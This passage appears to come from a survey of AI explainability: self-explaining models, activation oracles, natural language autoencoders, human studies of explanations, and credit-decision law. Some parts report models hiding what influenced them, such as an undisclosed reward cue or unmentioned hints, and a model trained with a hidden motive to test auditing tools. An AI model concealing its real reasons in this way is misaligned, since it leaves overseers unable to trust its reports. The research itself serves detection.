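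Training also worked better for hints in favour of an answer than for hints against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts used a score that combined the share of influenced answers the simulator caught with the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly passed. This score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Hints against an answer changed the model's choice almost as often, so the model was relying on them, but training did little to make it disclose this in its explanations.

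*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests stated reasons in both directions. It explains reward models, which score other models' replies during training. Suppose the candidate reason for a high score is that the reply gives a concrete example. The method adds an example to a low-scoring reply and removes one from a high-scoring reply. If the first score rises and the second falls, the reason becomes a preferred training example. This is good evidence that the edits affect the score, but adding an example also makes a reply longer, and the reward model may be responding to the length.

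### Learning from interpretability tools

Tests on inputs and outputs cannot show what happens between them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, run interpretability tools on a model and train a copy of it to state the tools' findings in words. The loss is the usual one for a language model:

L = −E[log p(T(M, q) | q)].

Here q is a question about the model M, T(M, q) is the tool's answer, p is the probability that the copy gives to that answer, and E takes the average over questions. Li and colleagues used three types of question:

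- What does a given pattern in the activations respond to? If it is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer might be "city names".
- What happens if an activation from another text replaces one of the model's own? When the model reads "Paris is the capital of", for instance, an activation from "Rome is the capital of" might change its next word from "France" to "Italy".
- Would the model answer a multiple-choice question differently without the hint at the end, and if so, how?

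For the last two types, the table shows how often an explainer's whole answer about Qwen3-8B was right.

| Question | Qwen, trained | Llama, trained | Qwen, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing an activation | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference. Before training, Qwen said in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the true rate was about half. Qwen was also better than Llama at explaining Qwen, which fits Mayne and colleagues' finding that models have a small advantage in explaining themselves.

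A copy of Qwen has an advantage in predicting what Qwen would answer without a hint because it can answer the question again. Its answer will tend to draw on the same facts and contain the same mistakes, so the advantage doesn't require the copy to have observed anything about how the hint worked.

The results for activation patterns are similar. Llama 3.1 8B described its own patterns better than Qwen3-8B did, and slightly better than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But the older Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1 8B's patterns just as well. Li and colleagues conclude that having activations similar to those of the model being explained helps. Similarity also reduces the amount of training data needed, which matters because tool-generated labels take a lot of resources to produce. A judge scored the models' descriptions by comparing them with reference descriptions. With 0.8% of the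 training examples, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own, lower, final score.

A model that learns from a tool can also learn the tool's mistakes. Random errors do little harm, and the trained Llama's descriptions predicted the patterns' activity slightly better than the labels it had learned from. Systematic errors are more serious, because the model would repeat them and any test against the same tool would count them as correct. Li and colleagues recommend checking these self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. Another complication is that they froze the original model and trained a copy, so the copy describes a model from which it now differs.

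### Asking questions of an activation

Li and colleagues' explainers answer the kinds of question they were trained on. Anthropic has trained more general ones, called activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary English. It is trained on questions whose answers are already known. For example, the other model was given a hidden instruction to talk like a pirate, or the activation came from a text whose next words are known.

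In one test, researchers trained a model to give clues to a secret word without stating it, then gave the model's activations to the oracle and asked for the word. Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tests, including this one, even though the oracles had never trained on activations from the altered models.

The main doubt is whether an answer comes from the activation or from the oracle's own reasoning. An activation in the lender's model might contain an applicant's name and postcode, and an oracle might infer the applicant's ethnicity from them even though the lender's model had not. Its answer could then be right about the applicant's ethnicity but wrong about why the application was refused. A question such as "Did the model consider ethnicity?" can also give the oracle a clue to guess from.

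### From activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders avoid the leading question by having none. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of a language model. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text z. The second, the reconstructor R, sees only the text and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

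L = E‖h − R(z)‖².

Nobody has to write a correct description, because the target is the activation itself, which the researchers can record exactly and in any quantity.

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average had an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction an error of 0.3, the score would be 0.7. The researchers' autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

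The formula does not require z to mean anything to a person, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. Both networks therefore started with ordinary supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each, and the networks learned to translate between these summaries and the activations. This training alone produced a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Later training also penalized the networks for drifting too far from this starting point.

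The researchers then tested whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

To test whether a description captures something the model uses, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus usually ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before Opus had written any of the second line, the autoencoder's description mentioned a rabbit.

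The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and they added the difference to Opus's activation at the line break. When they made the change strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstructed one had no effect on the rhyme.

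An edit that inserts "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids that objection. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but included a line in its instructions indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the description of its activations. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applying the difference in the same way made odd answers much more common. The set-up was fragile, and the effect of the reward did not reappear in the public version of Opus. Still, the edited words were about the model's situation, not its answer, so the result is better evidence that the description had captured part of the cause.

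### Descriptions with false details

The descriptions also contain fabrications. In the couplet experiment, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as an example of an error that is easy to catch by rereading the original. A false statement about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch.

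Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant during training while reconstruction improved. Broad claims about the subject were more often true than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more reliable than those that appeared only once. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by other means.

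Reconstruction tolerates such errors because a false sentence can still carry useful information. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the text did not mention. The name would still lead the reconstructor to produce an activation for Korean history. In general, deleting a false but relevant claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting an irrelevant one did.

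Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this a general objection. Reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and a text can do that while describing the activation wrongly. A library shelf mark, for example, identifies a book without describing its plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system built by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back was working, not that the descriptions were good. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that reconstruction can depend on the wording of a false claim.

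The objection is right about what the loss guarantees, but there is evidence that the descriptions are useful. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and gave it to an automated investigator. Without access to the model's training data, the investigator found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in fewer than 3% with other tools. The descriptions can therefore be worth consulting for leads, even if their details are often wrong.

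### When a better score stops helping

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested how far better reconstruction makes descriptions more useful. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds. Every measure of usefulness improved greatly during the first 100. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became better at revealing a secret word and worse at revealing the century in which an author had written or how the model had done a sum without writing out the steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the lost information may do little to help rebuild an activation, so training replaces it with something that helps more.

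They also tried to reduce the false claims directly. In a short final stage of training, a judge rewarded claims it could confirm from the text and penalised those it could refute. The descriptions became considerably more accurate. But when they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which are hard to refute.

Another of their tests is close to the applicant's question. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark always indicated the correct option, until the last question, where it indicated a wrong one. When Qwen got that question wrong, a judge had to decide from the autoencoder's description whether Qwen would have answered differently without the mark. Neither longer training nor any of the researchers' improvements to the method raised the score on this test. They think this may be because activations carry little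 information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, even a perfect description of an activation would not show an applicant what would have changed the decision.

### Explanation recast as prediction

Each of these methods supplies the missing answer Y, and so turns explanation into a task of predicting something that researchers can record.

| Source of the answer | What the explanation has to match or predict | A bad explanation that could still score well |
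|---|---|---|
| People's reasons | The words that a person wrote | A sensible reason that the model did not use |
| Changed inputs | Whether or how the answer changes | One that names the right factor but misstates its role |
| Interpretability tools | The tool's finding | One that repeats the tool's mistake |
| Reconstruction | The activation | A false statement that identifies the right activation |

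The clearest case is *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), because its explanations are forecasts. The researchers trained a language model to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 imaginary coins, each with its own bias. For 50 of the coins, the model also learned to state the bias. For 40 of the others, the researchers asked the model for the bias and rewarded it according to how well its answer predicted its own flips. If the model produces seven heads in ten flips, a stated bias of 0.7 scores 7 ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.3 = −6.11, better than the −6.93 for a stated bias of 0.5. On ten coins left out of this training, the R² between the stated biases and the model's actual ones rose from 0.24 to 0.64.

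The score doesn't depend on human opinion, and anyone can recompute it. Researchers can also test the result on new cases, as they would test a loan-default model on new loans. A model that describes its coins badly gets a bad score even if its prose is convincing.

Rewarding a model for accurate reports of its own behaviour loses the distinction between predicting and explaining that the barometer illustrates. A model that correctly reports a bias of 0.7 describes its behaviour but not the computation behind it. Two networks could produce the same flips through quite different computations and earn the same reward for the same report. The changed-input methods come closer to identifying causes because they intervene on the input, but they cover only the changes that somebody thought to try. If the lender never varies the postcode during training, no reward depends on whether the explanations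 mention it.

Training on predictions also favours statements that are hard to get wrong. In a second experiment, Pres and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B state rules about which requests it would refuse, and rewarded it when its behaviour matched the rules. In early attempts, the model often reported that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. That may have been accurate by the model's own standard of safety, but it was too vague to predict refusals. The researchers had to require more specific rules and have several judges with different ethical outlooks apply them, so that a vague rule would produce disagreement. After that, another model read the rules and wrote requests that Llama should refuse, and Llama refused 92% of them, compared with 36% before training.

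The same reward can also work in reverse, training the model's behaviour to match fixed rules. Pres and colleagues did this too, and the share of harmful requests that got past the model in a standard test fell from 15% to 0.5%. A lender could likewise write down acceptable reasons for refusing a loan and train its model to decide by them. The explanations would become more accurate because the decisions had changed. Pres and colleagues warn that this may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words, so the lender would have to check whether its forecasts had become less accurate.

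## What explanations do for the people who receive them

The scores researchers use to train self-explaining models don't depend on whether the explanations help anyone. The refused applicant and the lender's engineer both want an explanation they can act on, and experiments can test whether people do such tasks better with an explanation than without one.

### What people want when they ask why

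Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. Miller draws four conclusions that, in his view, most AI researchers did not know about:

- People ask why one thing happened instead of another, as the van driver did about the motorway. Miller calls the alternative the foil.
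- They expect one or two causes selected from many.
- They find statistics unsatisfying unless a cause comes with them.
- They explain things in conversation, and adapt what they say to what the listener already believes.

Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. When a user asks why it labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, the program mentions only that this animal has eight legs and beetles have six. In Miller's simplified table, spiders and beetles also differ in their wings and in the number and type of their eyes, but the legs are enough to answer the question.

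An event is easier to explain when it is contrasted with a foil. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that answering a contrastive question requires understanding only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event.

A complete account of a large model's computation would be too long for a person to check. A language model with eight billion parameters does roughly eight billion multiplications for each token, which would take a person about 250 years to check at one per second. The account would also not show what was different about an applicant whom the lender refused, because most of the steps would look much the same for one it accepted.

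Selection has a cost, however, because whoever selects the causes can leave out the embarrassing ones.

### One estimate, three readers

Suppose a life insurer's model reads an applicant's medical record and estimates a 0.30 chance of heart disease within ten years. The insurer refuses cover. An engineer finds that the estimate would have been 0.18 without the record's statin prescription. Statins lower the risk of heart disease, but doctors prescribe them mainly to people already at high risk, so the model has learned a real pattern.

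The developer needs to know whether the pattern will last. If doctors begin prescribing statins to healthier people, the model will overestimate those people's risk, and detecting this requires an explanation that covers many patients. The applicant's doctor needs to know that the prescription is probably a proxy for a history of high cholesterol, and that the model's estimate of 0.18 without the prescription does not predict what would happen if the applicant stopped taking the drug. The applicant wants to know whether the record is correct and what might change the decision. Telling the applicant only about the 0.18 estimate would be faithful to the model, but it might persuade them to give up a drug they need.

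In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) argues that an explanation should identify something that can be changed to get the result its recipient wants. Developers can change the model, and regulators can restrict how companies use it, so Yao rejects any single standard for explanations.

### When an explanation adds nothing

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose to value an explanation by how much it improves a decision. They start by specifying the possible actions a, the possible states of the world s, the probability of each state, and the utility u(a, s) of taking an action in a given state. For a loan, the actions are lending and refusing, the states are repayment and default, and the utilities are the lender's gains and losses. The best average result that anyone could achieve with information V is

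R(V) = E[max over a of E[u(a, s) | V]].

An ideal reasoner looks at the information, works out how probable each state is, takes the best action, and repeats this for every case.

Suppose half of a lender's applicants have a 0.10 chance of default and half have a 0.30 chance, and the application form shows which group each person belongs to. As before, the lender gains £1,000 from a repaid loan and loses £5,000 on a default. Without the forms, an ideal reasoner would assign every applicant a 0.20 chance of default. Lending would then lose an average of £200 per applicant, so the reasoner would refuse everyone and make nothing. With the forms, the reasoner would lend only to the safer half and make an average of £400 per loan. That is £200 per applicant across both groups, so the forms are worth £200 per applicant.

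Now add an explanation that software has computed from the form and the model's prediction. Guo and colleagues prove that it is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has both:

R(form, prediction, explanation) = R(form, prediction).

The explanation contains no information about the borrower beyond what is in the form and the prediction, so a lender could make the same decision from those two alone. By the same argument, if the form contains everything the model uses, the prediction adds no information about the borrower.

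Loan officers are not ideal reasoners. One who overlooks the warning signs and lends to everyone loses £200 per applicant. An explanation that draws attention to those signs could improve this result by £400, turning the loss into a £200 profit. But telling the officer that 20% of applicants default should be enough to stop the losses, which is half of that improvement. Guo and colleagues regard a gain larger than the value of the information itself as a sign that the experiment was poorly designed.

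The proof applies to someone who has the inputs and is deciding something about the world. A refused loan applicant has the application form but not the model, and wants to know how the lender reached its decision. Even a short explanation can contain new information for them.

Guo and colleagues used this approach to reanalyse two experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, they did little better than someone who knew only how common fakes were, which left plenty of room to improve. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations added almost no useful information to what people had already worked out, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1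 percentage points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure before anyone ran the study.

In the hotel study, highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, although nobody could learn from them what the model relied on.

### Following good and bad advice alike

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which reports the experiment on book and beer reviews, points out that earlier studies had found explanations helpful only when the AI was more accurate than the people using it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone, the AI scored 87.0% alone, and people with the AI's help scored 74.6%. In such a study, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will raise their scores, even if they understand nothing more about it. The paper suggests that this may have happened with the hotel reviews.

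Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their studies involved 1,626 participants and three tasks: beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. Together they scored 89% without explanations and 88% when the AI highlighted the words that supported its recommendation. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any task.

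Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Suppose the AI is right about 42 of 50 reviews. If explanations raise acceptance of its correct advice from 90% to 95%, a person gains 2.1 correct answers on average. If they also raise acceptance of its wrong advice from 50% to 75%, the person loses 2.0. Overall accuracy barely changes, even though the person catches half as many of the AI's mistakes.

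The pattern extends beyond these tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference, but the results did depend on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice is wrong.

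Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this conclusion is too pessimistic. They reexamined the same studies and found that only ten of the 74 papers had any condition in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Among the results with explanations, human-AI teams tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone when participants got this feedback, and clearly did worse when they didn't.

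The idea is sensible, since people need some way to learn when to trust an explanation. But only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and no study had varied the feedback experimentally. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their human-AI teams outperformed both the person and the AI working alone, but the teams did just as well without explanations. A loan officer would also have to wait months or years for this kind of feedback.

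### Fluent explanations from language models

The early experiments mostly used highlighted words or short notes, and a language model can write a much more convincing argument. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such arguments help. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Three-quarters also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

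None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. These participants were told the correct answer after every case, so feedback alone was not enough to make the explanations useful.

Some people hardly read explanations at all. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked participants to predict which university students would drop out, then showed them an AI's suggestion with an explanation and let them change their answers. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who were shown it missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with their first answer in all of these cases, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, participants' accuracy still rose from 65.5% to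 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, close to the AI's 73%. People can evidently benefit from advice without studying the reasons for it.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few clearly positive results, but for only one of its two tasks. In the other, 27 students solved visual puzzles by picking the missing panel of a grid. Their accuracy was 37.0% before they saw the AI's answer, 49.8% after they saw it and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, although their accuracy did not improve at that step.

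In a second study of the puzzles, with 100 students, the AI was right about six of ten questions. Students who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of its mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the probability of each possible answer. The differences in correction rate among the AI-assisted groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055), and the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

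In the other task, 80 students in four groups of 20 worked on LSAT questions, again with an AI that answered about six in ten correctly.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
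| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who received the language model's explanations accepted more good advice and caught more mistakes. They were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60%. The groups were small, and Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of mistakes, which is probably a copying error. The two tasks also used different AI models, so the type of task may not explain the contrast.

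Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that readers can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself, and a bad argument may reveal that the answer is wrong. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had cut them to at most two sentences, which may have left less to check. If so, the students benefited from a justification of the answer, which would have helped them just as much if ChatGPT-5 had arrived at the answer in some quite different way.

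Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to understand the model. Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that self-explanations help people predict a model's answers to related questions. But someone who can predict a model well may still not know when to overrule it.

### Training explanations on people's decisions

A developer can train a model directly on whether its explanations improve people's decisions. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, where the task was to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. They took Reddit posts written before the release of ChatGPT and had GPT-5.4 write a new version of each. Language models then wrote explanations that hinted at what to look for without stating a verdict. With these hints, 2,452 volunteers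 made about 21,000 decisions and were right only 51.3% of the time.

The researchers used the decisions to train a simulator that estimates the probability q that a person who sees a given text and explanation will decide correctly. They then trained the open model Qwen 3.6 to write explanations, with ln q as the reward. If a new hint raises the estimated probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward rises from −0.69 to −0.51. The method again supplies the missing answer Y, here the true author of the text, and judges an explanation by how likely a reader is to identify that author.

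Shu and colleagues randomly assigned 1,277 people to seven groups. Those who saw only the text scored 50.2%, no better than guessing, while those who also saw the specially trained explanations scored 63.8%. The groups that saw five other kinds of explanation scored between 51.2% and 55.2%. One of those kinds was trained on nearly 19,000 judgements about which explanations people preferred, so the explanations people like are apparently not the ones that help them most. The method also raised accuracy in guessing the party of a speaker in the US Congress from 50.7% to 61.7%.

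This is strong evidence that explanations can improve decisions, but the improvement may have little to do with understanding. Most of the ordinary explanations for AI-written texts pointed to signs of human writing, but after training, 81.4% pointed to signs of AI writing. The hints may therefore work mostly by revealing the model's verdict. No group saw the verdict alone. Qwen was right 76.4% of the time when it took a participant's role, so people might have done even better by following its answers.

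The reward does not require a hint to describe what the model relied on. A company could also use the same method to steer people towards the decision it prefers by changing which answer counts as correct.

### The right to a reason

A loan applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know the actual reasons for it, and some laws require lenders to give those reasons. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions that concern them.

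The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this right in February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost only €10 a month, and the customer had a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

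According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the ruling requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. If the company believes that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the material to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The court also held that sending someone only the algorithm is not enough. It added that it may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, which comes close to recommending counterfactual explanations.

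Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so it may add little to the GDPR for a fully automated loan refusal. It could matter more where a loan officer makes the final decision with the system's help.

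The Act's original timetable set 2 August 2026 as the date when Article 86 would begin to apply. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, including the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. A delay would make it uncertain how far an applicant can rely on Article 86 in the meantime. The GDPR right does not depend on that timetable.

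In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons in an adverse-action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that this applies even when an algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify the reasons. Mentioning internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough, according to the law firm Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022).

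The CFPB withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons.

A lawful notice can still give the applicant very little information. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. To choose the main reasons from a credit score, the lender may compare the applicant either with people who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants. Changing the comparison can reverse the order of the reasons, as the two reference applicants in the earlier SHAP example showed. Both European and American law require the real reasons for a decision, but when the model is complicated, a regulator has the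 same difficulty as a researcher in finding out what those reasons were.

### When tested accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors should not insist on explanations from AI. Medicine often relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. They trust these drugs because careful tests have shown that the drugs work, whereas theories about how a treatment works have often turned out to be wrong. London concludes that doctors should ask for similar test evidence that an AI system works for the specific use they have in mind.

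*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

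For a woman deciding whether to accept AI-supported screening, a trial of this kind is better evidence than a map of the pixels that influenced the software. It also tests what happens when doctors use the system, which the past records in the pneumonia project could not show.

Outcome tests are much less helpful to someone who wants to contest a single decision. Suppose a credit agency has mistakenly added three missed payments to one file in every 200. A lender's model could still forecast defaults very accurately overall, and might outperform loan officers in a trial, but this wouldn't help an applicant whose file contains the error. If the lender gives "three missed payments" as its reason for refusing a loan, an applicant who has never missed one will see the mistake at once. This only works if the lender gives the real reason. If its letter mentions only high debts, the applicant would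 not know to check the payment record.

Mistakes in screening are also more likely to be discovered than mistaken loan refusals. If radiologists recall a woman unnecessarily, she will have further tests, and if they miss a cancer, it will often become apparent later. When a lender wrongly refuses a loan, there is no repayment record to reveal the mistake, so the applicant may be the only person with a reason to look for it.
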